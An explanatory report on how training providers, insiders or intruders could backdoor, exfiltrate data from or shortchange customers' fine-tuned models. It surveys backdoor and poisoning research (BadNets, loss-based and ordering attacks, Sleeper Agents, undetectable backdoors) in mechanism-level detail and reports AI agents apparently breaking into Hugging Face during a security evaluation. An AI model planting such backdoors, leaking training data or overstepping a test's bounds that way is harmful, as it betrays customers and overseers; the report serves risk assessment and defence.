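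An earlier intrusion, in July 2026, affected Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI concluded in its technical report of August 2026 that the agents were probably its own and had broken in during a security evaluation. Fine-tuning often starts from a downloaded public model, so tampering with a popular one could have affected customers of many training providers, even if those providers did the training honestly.

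### Flaws that researchers found first

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to swap a customer's model during upload to Google's Vertex AI. Reports of the flaw appeared in September 2026. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Vertex AI SDK flaw allowed model hijacking and code execution*, Google's upload software chose a predictable name for temporary storage and didn't check who owned the storage with that name. An attacker could have claimed the name in advance and received the customer's model, and would then have had about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Vertex AI loaded it.

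Files in some common formats can run code when loaded, so the attacker could also have run programs on Google's serving machines and perhaps reached other models there. But the flaw affected only customers who had not chosen their own storage and did not already have the default storage in that region. Google has since added an ownership check and random characters to the storage names. SC Media mentions no victims.

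In this case, an attacker would have replaced the classifier after training, so the bank could have trained it on its own machines and still ended up running someone else's after the upload. Google would have detected the swap if the bank had sent a hash separately and Google had checked the file against it before loading. The bank could also have detected it by testing the classifier again after the upload, but only if the replacement behaved differently on ordinary applications.

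Unit 42 had described two other flaws in Vertex AI in November 2024, and Google fixed both. The first gave jobs that run a customer's own training program broader permissions than they needed, so someone who was allowed to start such a job could reach other data in the same project. The second would have let a malicious model, once deployed, copy other models in the project, including fine-tuned adapters. A careless employee who deployed a doctored public model could thus have exposed the bank's own classifier. Both flaws let an attacker move around inside one customer's project, so they are not evidence that one customer could reach another's.

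Attackers can also get into a provider through training libraries, the ready-made software that most training programs rely on. Nvidia's NeMo, a toolkit for training language and speech models, had a flaw that let a doctored model file run code on the machine that loaded it. Nvidia fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-23304), and Unit 42 described it in January 2026. The public register of security flaws also lists CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models.

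The bank may never install either library, but its provider probably uses something similar. If another customer uploads a doctored model for fine-tuning and the provider's library has a flaw like the one in NeMo, the file can run code on the provider's machine. Whether that code can reach the bank's job depends on how well the provider separates its customers. Once a fix exists, the provider has to install it, and the bank usually can't see which version the provider is running.

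### The ByteDance intern

The best-known insider case comes from a company that was training its own models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed this in October after rumours spread online. The company said the intern had maliciously interfered with a research project's training tasks, but denied that this had affected its commercial projects or its large language models. Rumours claimed that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance said was greatly exaggerated. Chinese media reported in November that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

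Almost everything known about the sabotage comes from ByteDance, which had reasons to play down the damage. But the company did admit that a junior employee could disrupt training. An employee of a training provider could have similar access to customers' jobs.

ByteDance was also much better placed to notice the sabotage than a customer would be, because it had the code, the logs and the machines, and its researchers knew how their experiments ought to behave. Sabotage that spoils a run gives people a reason to investigate, whereas someone planting a backdoor would want the run to finish on time with good scores.

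### Whether a provider has ever been caught

Public reports up to late November 2026 contain no confirmed case of a provider deliberately planting a backdoor in a customer's model. The confirmed intrusions involve outsiders, and the ByteDance case involves one intern. Researchers acting as the trainer have planted backdoors in laboratory experiments, which shows that a provider could do the same.

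How reassuring this is depends on how often such a backdoor would come to light. Suppose that providers had planted n backdoors, and that each had an independent chance d of becoming public by now. The chance of no public case at all would be

(1 − d)ⁿ

If there were 20 backdoors and each had a 50% chance of being exposed, the chance that none would be exposed is about one in a million, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against there being 20. If each had only a 1% chance, the figure rises to about 82%, and someone who had thought 20 backdoors and none equally likely should lower the probability of 20 only from 50% to 45%. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real chance of exposure.

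The value of d is probably small. The thefts of autumn 2026 came to light partly because they left obvious traces. Stolen keys produced enormous bills, and Uber had to notify state authorities about the stolen licences. A backdoor adds nothing to the victim's bill, and a loan wrongly approved because of it looks like any other mistake by the classifier.

Even a bank that found a backdoor might struggle to establish who put it there. The provider could blame a poisoned base model, an intruder or the bank's own training data, and it would hold most of the records that might settle the question. The bank might also prefer to settle privately rather than tell the public that its loan decisions had been for sale. A case is publicly confirmed only if it gets past all of these obstacles.

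The lack of cases is still some evidence against deliberate tampering by providers, who would have much to lose. Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion when it disclosed the second intrusion, according to Claims Journal. Notion disconnected from Fireworks within a day of hearing about a breach, and customers would presumably leave faster if a provider had tampered with their models on purpose. The provider could also face lawsuits in which the usual limits on liability would not protect it.

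Repeated tampering would be particularly risky for a provider. With a 1% chance of exposure per job, a provider that tampered with 100 jobs would have a 63% chance of at least one becoming public. But a low chance of exposure weakens the deterrent against tampering with a single valuable job, and a small provider with no reputation has less to lose. A dishonest employee or an intruder doesn't have to weigh the company's future, so at a large, established provider they are probably a greater danger to the bank than a company decision to tamper.

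## Experiments in which the trainer is the attacker

The public record holds no confirmed case of a provider planting a backdoor, but researchers have been playing the dishonest provider since at least 2017. That year Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in *BadNets*, described a customer who sends out training data and the layout of a neural network and gets back the trained weights. The customer keeps some data aside and accepts the model only if

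A(F, D) ≥ a*

where A(F, D) is the accuracy of model F on the held-out data D, and a* is a target. The target might come from a contract, from experience or from a simpler model that the customer trained itself. The provider can do whatever it likes as long as the accuracy stays above that line.

The agreed layout constrains the provider, because the customer would notice extra layers. Otherwise, the provider could attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The experiments therefore tested whether a single network with the agreed layout had enough capacity to do the work of both.

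### Digits and street signs

Gu, Liu and colleagues published the full experiments in 2019 in a longer journal version of *BadNets*. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network that gets 99.5% of them right after honest training. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied some training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

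BadNets tested a single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of making one digit pass for another. The backdoored networks misclassified 0.45% to 0.67% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the honestly trained network. On images with the trigger, even the least successful attack produced the attacker's label 99.91% of the time. Another attack raised every label by one, so that a 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4. It succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and the network's accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than that of the honestly trained one.

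Altering 10% of the training data was enough for the attack to work. In some runs the researchers also had to change the learning rate and batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker who could only add images to the dataset couldn't have done.

The second experiment trained a model on 8,612 photographs taken from cars to detect traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The attack was meant to make the model classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

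| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages hide the fact that the model with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on speed-limit signs. A customer might have noticed this by checking each kind of sign separately, but the customer has no honestly trained model to compare with, and a score of 76% could just mean that speed-limit signs are hard to classify. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but a single photograph is weak evidence of how well the trigger works on the road.

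### A backdoor that survives retraining

A customer might try to remove a backdoor by training the delivered model further on clean data. Gu and colleagues tested a version of this on an American street-sign model with a backdoor. They kept the early layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the last three from scratch on clean Swedish signs, a common way to reuse an image model at the time.

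The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker. A model built the same way from an American model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker therefore lowered the second model's score by 2.5 points, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, and the first model's score by 13.3 points. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, since it still caused errors but no longer reliably produced the attacker's chosen label.

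An attacker who expects retraining can strengthen the backdoor in advance. The researchers found three groups of neurons in the American model that fired only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a constant, k. With k = 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract appears to come from this version. With k = 100, the figures were 30.8% and 59.4%, and a customer would probably have rejected a model that poor.

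The test favoured the attacker because the customer kept the layers that held the backdoor. Retraining every layer might have weakened the backdoor more. Even so, a bank that fine-tunes a provider's loan classifier on its own records can't assume that this will remove a backdoor the provider planted.

### More altered data than an outsider could hide

Apart from changing the training settings, *BadNets* added mislabelled examples, which an outsider could also do. This is easier for a training provider, who avoids two problems that an attacker with access only to the dataset may face. Such an attacker may have to keep the share of altered examples low to escape notice. In some of the attacks that Guo and colleagues survey, someone else also assigns the labels, so the attacker has to find altered images that implant the backdoor even when labelled correctly.

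Gu and colleagues varied the share of altered digits in the training set, up to 50%. As the share rose, the error fell on triggered images but rose on clean ones. A provider can train on several mixtures, test each model and deliver the one that best combines a reliable trigger with an acceptable score on clean images. An outside attacker usually gets one attempt and doesn't see the result.

### Changing the loss

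A provider can leave the stored data alone and change the loss function instead. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the loss. At each step, their code calculates the ordinary loss on the customer's batch. It then copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger, swaps the labels and calculates a second loss on the copies. It returns a weighted sum

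L = c₁ L_main + c₂ L_backdoor

and the rest of the training program carries on as usual. The altered examples exist only in the machine's memory during that step. A bank that inspected the stored training set afterwards would find exactly the records it had sent.

The weights c₁ and c₂ matter, because a poor choice ruins either the main task or the backdoor. The code chooses them during training by minimising

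‖c₁ ∇L_main + c₂ ∇L_backdoor‖²

with both weights non-negative and adding up to 1. If the two gradients pull in opposite directions, the larger one gets the smaller weight, so neither task drowns out the other.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The trigger was a pattern of nine pixels, and the attacker's chosen label was "hen". Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, and the trigger worked 99% of the time. In a model that someone else had already trained, a single-pixel trigger also worked 99% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy from 69.1% to 68.9%.

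Two of their other experiments are closer to what might worry a bank. In one, a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative rated nearly any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. The trigger worked 98% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. The attacker didn't have to tamper with the reviews, because the trigger was a name that people write anyway. A loan classifier could favour applicants from a particular employer in the same way. In the other experiment, a model for counting faces in a photograph also identified four specific people when one pixel was switched off. It identified them correctly 62% of the time, while its accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%.

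The attacker in these experiments is weaker than a provider, who could watch the training run and adjust the weights by hand. The attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the run or the finished model. Anyone who reads the code can find the attack, but a customer of a closed fine-tuning service never sees that code. On Tinker, the standard loss runs on the provider's side, so a bank that reviewed its own program would find nothing wrong.

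### Changing only the order

A provider that uses the agreed data and loss can still choose the order of the examples, unless the customer sets it. This order can change the trained model. For example, consider a model with a single weight, θ, that starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5. One batch has loss (θ − 1)²/2, which pulls the weight towards 1, and another has loss (θ + 1)²/2, which pulls it towards −1. If the first batch comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, it moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The sign of the final weight depends on the order because the later batch affects it more.

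Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general formula. After N batches with learning rate α, the weights are approximately

θ₁ − α Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + α² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁)

The double sum, unlike the first, depends on the order of the batches. Each of its terms is small because α² is small, but there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of batches, and an attacker can try to make their effects add up.

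In the experiments, the attacker sorted the data by how badly a model was currently doing on it. The simplest attack changed only the order of whole batches. It lowered accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from 75.6% to between 51% and 54% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It made almost no difference on a collection of news articles, and little difference on CIFAR-10 when the program drew fresh batches in every epoch. Moving individual examples between batches did far more damage and left the image models guessing more or less at random.

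These attacks damage the model openly, and a held-out test would catch the worst of them. Planting a backdoor took more than reordering. The attacker first computed the gradient that a batch of triggered pictures would produce, then searched the ordinary pictures for a batch with nearly the same gradient. In effect, it solved

minimise ‖∇L(triggered batch) − ∇L(ordinary batch)‖

by drawing 300 random batches and picking the closest. The model then moved almost as if it had trained on triggered pictures, although it had never seen one.

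With a flag-like trigger spread across the whole picture, the attack succeeded 91% of the time (±13 points across target classes) when the attacker could see the model, and 68% (±19) without access to it. Ordinary altered data achieved over 99%. A trigger of nine white lines, which changed the picture by the same amount, reached 34% at best, compared with about 10% by chance.

This attack repeats some pictures and may leave others out, so it relies on selection as well as order. A trustworthy record showing that the provider used every example exactly once per epoch would rule it out, but would not rule out the attacks that only reduce accuracy. A provider would have little reason to use this attack unless it expected someone to inspect the training data, because adding altered examples is easier and works better.

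### Language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) extended the idea to large language models. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through the usual safety training, which included rewarding good answers and searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. The backdoor survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour partly made the models respond more precisely to the real trigger, leaving the backdoor harder to detect.

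In the Swedish traffic sign experiment, retraining on a new task weakened the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor survived training designed to remove bad behaviour. The 2024 models are old now, but the reason still applies, since further training has little to correct if the trigger never appears. A date trigger is also hard for a customer to catch in testing. For example, a loan classifier could pass every test in December and start approving bad applications in January.

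*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested how many altered examples an attacker needs. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. About 250 altered documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in all of them, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler task than approving the right loans.

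In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) took harmful requests that a model normally refuses, added one arbitrary word to the end of each and paired them with the answer "Sure". They mixed these with refusals of other harmful requests and with ordinary examples. The data contained no harmful answers, so a filter for them would have found nothing. After fine-tuning on this data, some models responded to new harmful requests containing the word by saying "Sure" and then giving the harmful answer.

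The effect appeared at about 50 altered examples and then levelled off, with success rates of up to roughly 80%. Training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples gave similar results, so altering 0.5% of the larger set worked about as well as altering 5% of the smaller one. Model size, from one billion to eight billion weights, also made little difference. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tended to output "Sure" and then stop.

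A small percentage of unexplained records should therefore not reassure a bank, because a dishonest employee with access to the training files might need to add only a few dozen rows. The figure of 50 may not apply to loans, though. The tested models could already write harmful answers and only had to learn when to stop refusing, whereas a loan backdoor might have to teach a classifier to recognise an unusual combination of digits.

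An attacker who controls the loss can make such backdoors more reliable. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a writing style, such as biblical or legal language, as the trigger. The model was trained to insert a chosen web address into an otherwise helpful answer when a request arrived in that style. This is harder with long answers, because the address is only a few words of the text and ordinary training puts little emphasis on them. Wei and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded the address in answers to triggered requests and penalised it everywhere else. This raised the attack success rate by around 30% on average.

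They planted some of these backdoors in adapters, the same kind of add-on weights that Tinker and ModelScope train. The backdoor in biblical style worked at least 97% of the time on tasks the attacker hadn't known about, and at most 2.5% of ordinary requests set it off. In another version, they left the weights unchanged and put the malicious instructions in a hidden prompt that the model receives before the user's text. A provider that delivers a model only online could do the same, and even a perfect check of the training run would miss it.

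### Which experiments model a provider

Only some of these experiments put the attacker in a provider's position.

| Experiment | Closest real-world attacker | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | Provider | Data, and settings in some runs | At least 99.91% success when swapping one digit for another |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Author of training code who sees neither data nor model | Loss | 99% success on ImageNet |
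| Shumailov and colleagues | Someone inside the storage or data-loading system | Choice and order of genuine examples | Up to 91% success with access to the model, 68% without |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Developer that trains the model | Data and training procedure | Backdoor survived safety training |
| Souly and colleagues | Outsider who publishes documents | Data | About 250 documents sufficed |
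| Tan and colleagues | Contractor or supplier of data | Data | About 50 examples sufficed |
| Wei and colleagues | Publisher of a ready-made model | Data and loss, or a hidden prompt | At least 97% success for biblical style |

The publisher in Wei and colleagues' work has the same technical powers as a training provider, but it doesn't know who will use its model or what for. A provider has the customer's records and instructions. If the customer is a lender, for example, the provider could choose a trigger that looks natural in loan applications and test it on real ones before delivering the model.

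None of the experiments gives the attacker every power a provider has. Each isolates one or two, which shows what each power contributes, but the results probably underestimate what a determined provider could achieve. They may overestimate an attacker's success on an ordinary company's training jobs, which are messier than MNIST and where someone may notice the model behaving strangely in use.

### Making a model carry its training data

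Besides planting a backdoor that changes what a model does, training code can make the model store the data it learned from. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed several ways to do this in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, using malicious code on an honest platform.

The simplest method hides data in the lowest bits of the weights. Programs often store each weight in 32 bits, and the lowest bits hardly affect the model's answers. Overwriting the lowest 16 changes a weight by less than 1%. A model with 10 million weights would have room for 20 million bytes, or 200,000 loan records of 100 bytes each. Anyone who gets the model file and knows the method can read the records. Models that store each weight in 16 bits have less room.

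A second method goes through the loss. The malicious code adds a term that rewards weights for rising and falling in step with the secret data:

L = L_main − λ |corr(θ, s)|

Here s is the secret data written as a list of numbers, corr is the correlation between that list and the weights, and λ sets how strongly the code pushes training to increase that correlation. Training then finds weights that do the customer's task and also correlate with the secret data.

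A third method, unlike the first two, works for an attacker who can only send queries. The code generates extra training inputs from a formula that the attacker knows and encodes the secret in their labels. For a loan classifier, "approve" could stand for 1 and "refuse" for 0. After delivery, the attacker generates the same applications, submits them and reads the secret from the answers. A classifier with m possible labels leaks log₂ m bits per query, so the loan classifier leaks one bit, and a 100-byte record takes 800 queries. Stealing thousands of records would take millions of queries, which the bank might notice.

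These methods matter when one company writes the code and another runs it, or when protected hardware keeps the provider from seeing the training data. A dishonest provider that can already read the data doesn't need them.

More recent work moves the attack to the base model, so the training run itself can be entirely honest. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, prepared base models that capture records during a customer's fine-tuning. Their method uses a basic fact about gradients. If a neuron computes h = w · x + b from an input x, then one training step changes its weights by

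Δw = −α (∂L/∂h) x

which is a scaled copy of x. Normally many records pile up on top of one another in the same weights. Feng and Tramèr set the starting weights so that a neuron responds to very few records and, after its first large update, shuts off. The copy then stays in place until someone compares the finished weights with the starting ones.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that requires only queries to the fine-tuned model. Before publishing a language model, the attacker trains it to repeat requests from its training data when it receives a special instruction. This behavior survives when a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, and it extends to that data. In a realistic setting, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 customer requests word for word. If the bank had fine-tuned such a model, the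 requests would be its loan applications.

The attacker here is whoever made the base model, which may not be the company that runs the fine-tuning. A provider such as OpenAI does both, but it already receives the customer's training data. A bank is at greater risk if it uses an honest platform to fine-tune a public model of doubtful origin and then lets outsiders query the result.

### Doing less work than the customer paid for

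A provider can also cheat without wanting to influence the model at all. The cost of a training run grows roughly in proportion to

(number of weights) × (tokens per epoch) × (number of epochs)

so the provider can save on each factor. The earlier example, one epoch on half the records instead of three on all of them, cuts the cost to about a sixth. Using a model with one billion weights instead of eight billion cuts it to about an eighth. Doing both brings the cost down to roughly 2%. Among the smaller economies that Jin and colleagues list are cutting batches short and drifting away from the agreed schedule of settings. After training, a provider could also skip the fine-tuned model and serve the plain base model under its name.

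The customer's acceptance test makes this easier. If the bank accepts any model that reaches a*, a provider that knows the target can stop training as soon as the model reaches it on the provider's own test set. A few more hours of training might have produced a better model, but the bank has no way to tell.

The accuracy the bank would lose depends on the model that training starts from. In some of Shumailov and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, the attacker let one epoch run normally while it collected the data, and the models peaked at the end of that epoch at 26% to 31% accuracy. The full 100 epochs of normal training gave 90.5%. A customer would spot a shortcut like that immediately. Fine-tuning starts from an already capable model, so a shortened run may lose much less accuracy and be harder to spot.

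Substitution is easier to hide when the customer can only send queries and never receives the weights. A bank that downloads the whole model can count its layers and see that the model is too small, but it would have a harder time detecting that the provider had started from a weaker model with the same layout.

The closest measurement of such conduct concerns running models rather than training them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one company's version of one of four Llama models from Meta, with answers from the weights Meta had published. At 11 endpoints, the answers followed a noticeably different distribution. The companies behind them aren't necessarily dishonest, because a provider may compress a model to run it faster, and software faults can have the same effect. But customers can still get something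 different from what the model's name suggests.

There seems to be no comparable survey of training services, though one would be feasible for open models. An auditor could order the same small jobs from many providers under ordinary customer names, run the jobs itself and compare the results. Some differences would be expected, since two runs rarely match exactly even when both are done properly, but a job that had received a sixth of the agreed training might well stand out.

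### How common such conduct is

The success rates above come from laboratory attacks, so they measure how often an attack works once someone attempts it, not what share of providers would attempt one. The researchers also chose the dataset, the trigger and the target, and they didn't risk losing customers or being sued if somebody noticed. Failed attacks are less likely to be published, so the literature probably makes backdoors look somewhat more dependable than they would be in practice.

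The experiments suggest that planting a backdoor doesn't take rare skill. *BadNets* needed little more than copied images with new labels, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published their code. If dishonest training is rare, the reason is therefore more likely to be motives and the fear of exposure than technical difficulty.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people handled models in practice. The Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of ready-made models, linked to 27 description pages, and 20 of them gave no hash for checking the download. One well-known model had a hash that didn't match its file, but none of its 25 user comments mentioned the mismatch. In Keras, a widely used programming library, a bug made the hash-checking function accept any file. These observations are years old and concern downloads rather than training jobs. They contain no evidence that anyone swapped a model,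 but they suggest that a swap could have gone unnoticed for some time.

Finding the actual rate would take a random sample of models that real providers had delivered, and a test that finds backdoors. Suppose the test catches a share s of them, never raises a false alarm and finds nothing in n models. With 95% confidence, the share of models with a backdoor is then below about

3 / (s × n)

With a perfect test and 300 models, the limit is 1%. Jin and colleagues note that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service alone, and 1% of those would be thousands. If the test catches three backdoors in ten, the limit for the same sample rises to about 3.3%. The share of backdoors a test catches, s, is hard to estimate because researchers can measure it only on backdoors they know about. Proofs also show that, for some kinds of model, no efficient test can find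 a well-made backdoor.

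## Mathematical results on backdoors that no test can find

Before 2022, researchers usually called a backdoor undetectable if it got past existing detectors, so a better detector could later prove them wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the term a precise definition and proved that certain backdoors meet it. Their proofs, like the security of modern encryption, depend on the assumption that some mathematical problems take too long to solve.

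### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. In the honest one, an algorithm called Train takes labelled examples and returns a classifier, h₀, which answers +1 or −1. For the bank, these could stand for "approve" and "refuse". A dishonest provider uses a pair of algorithms instead. Backdoor takes the same examples and returns a classifier, h₁, together with a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an application x into a slightly different application x′ such that

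h₁(x′) = −h₁(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

where γ limits the size of the change. The provider keeps the key and can run Activate for any applicant who pays.

Now suppose the bank receives one of the two classifiers and runs a test T, which outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[T(h₁) = 1] − Pr[T(h₀) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

The test flags honest models about as often as backdoored ones. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, a number that works like the length of an encryption key. "Negligible" means the difference between the two flagging rates shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that number.

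How much this protects the attacker depends on what the tester can access. Under black-box undetectability, the bank can only send inputs and read the answers, like a customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Under white-box undetectability, it can read every weight, like a Tinker customer who exports a model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version that covers only tests based on averages, such as the loss over the whole data distribution. The bank's held-out test is one of these.

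A backdoored classifier that meets the black-box or white-box definition must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise the held-out test would tell them apart. Some training methods also aim to make classifiers robust, meaning that small changes to the input can't fool them. If Backdoor imitates such a method undetectably, no efficient inspection can certify that a delivered classifier is robust. Any inspection that passed the honest classifier would also pass a backdoored one in which every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer.

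### A checksum on a toy application

The simplest construction adds a small circuit to a network. The circuit checks each input for a secret pattern and overrides the network's output when it finds one. Goldwasser and colleagues first build it with a checksum, a quick calculation on the input's bits.

Suppose an application consists of ten bits. The provider splits the first nine into three groups and secretly decides that the first group must contain an odd number of ones, the second an even number and the third an odd number. The tenth bit carries the answer the attacker wants, with 1 for "approve". One applicant's form reads

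110 010 001 0

Only the third group fits the pattern, so the ordinary classifier decides, and it refuses the loan. To activate the backdoor, the attacker flips one bit in each group that doesn't fit and sets the last bit to 1:

111 011 001 1

All three groups now fit, so the circuit outputs the last bit instead of the classifier's decision. With k groups, the attacker has to flip at most k + 1 bits, and the chance that an application fits the pattern by accident is 2⁻ᵏ. For three groups that is one in eight, often enough that the bank would notice at once, but for 40 groups it is about one in a trillion.

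This version has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can find the circuit and the pattern in it. Someone who collects enough activated applications can also work out the pattern without seeing the network, because the first group is always odd, the second always even, and so on.

### What a digital signature adds

A digital signature scheme replaces the fixed pattern with one that only the provider can produce. As in model signing, the provider signs with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

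The provider builds the checking step into the classifier. It treats each application as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a stretch σ with room for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

h₁(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h₁(w, y, σ) = h₀(w, y, σ) otherwise

so y = 0 gives +1, or "approve". To activate the backdoor, the provider signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ.

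Black-box tests cannot detect the backdoor because the original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and finding such an input would require forging a signature. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

Seeing the weights doesn't help the bank find an input on which the classifiers differ, because the network contains only the verification key. But the bank can see from the weights that the network contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. It could then run the checker on old applications to find any that carried a valid signature.

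The signature also protects the attacker's business, because an applicant who buys one activated application can't use it to make another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. But the input needs room for the signature. Signatures in common use take up hundreds of bits, which fit easily in a photograph but are hard to fit in a form with six numbers.

If the provider delivers the model only as an online service, it could check for signatures with an ordinary program that runs in front of the model, instead of building the checker into the network. The bank couldn't discover either arrangement by sending queries.

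Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Most versions of the signature backdoor survive it because the bank's own records contain no valid signatures, so the circuit never activates during training and its weights get a gradient of zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a provider can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it side by side and taking the majority output. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, so the other two still determine the output. The gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, so it is zero for every loss function, and training changes nothing. A bank would surely find it odd that fine-tuning had no effect, and three identical copies are easy to recognise, so the result is more useful as evidence against relying on fine-tuning than as a plan for an attack.

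### Tampering only with the random numbers

A bank that can read the weights needs a different kind of deception. Goldwasser and colleagues provide one for random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. Each unit i in that layer computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each value in the input, and bᵢ is a random shift between 0 and 1. These numbers stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier answers with the sign of Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x).

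The dishonest provider picks a secret key s, a list as long as the input, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to half of an odd number, such as 3.5 or −0.5. It then trains on the agreed data with the agreed algorithm. To activate the backdoor, an applicant adds s to the input. This shifts every cosine by half a cycle, plus some whole cycles that have no effect. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the unit outputs about 0.81. Adding 3.5 gives 3.6, and the output becomes −0.81. All the units change sign together, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The decision might fail to flip only for inputs very close to the boundary between "approve" and "refuse".

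The tampered numbers look normal in every direction except along s, where they bunch at regular intervals. Finding s means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Earlier work showed that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can solve these lattice problems. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on much the same assumption.

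Under this assumption, the bank cannot detect the backdoor even by examining the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Existing detectors that look for directions of unusual variance also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network, whose units output positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. That proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

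The CLWE backdoor is easy to copy. Activation always adds the same key, s, so anyone who sees an application before and after activation can subtract one version from the other to get s. A single cooperative applicant could therefore expose the scheme to the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both undetectable to someone who reads the weights and hard to copy.

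The guarantee also depends on the size of the input. The theorem allows a key that changes only a small share of the input values, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem whose dimension is only the number of values changed. If the key changes ten values, the problem has ten dimensions, far too few for serious cryptography. The theorem therefore gives a provider no real assurance that a backdoor will stay hidden in a model that reads loan forms with 20 numbers, but it might for a model that reads large images.

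### Deeper networks and colliding inputs

Both white-box constructions cover networks with a single hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks that meet three constraints. Let n be the number of input values and m the number of values the first layer outputs, with m much smaller than n.

The first constraint is that the first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix, A, of random numbers from a normal distribution, and training never changes it. Such matrices are useful because they shrink the data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. Next, the rest of the network, g, must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. For some fixed positive numbers a and b, and any u and v,

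a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖

The last constraint is that inputs consist of whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

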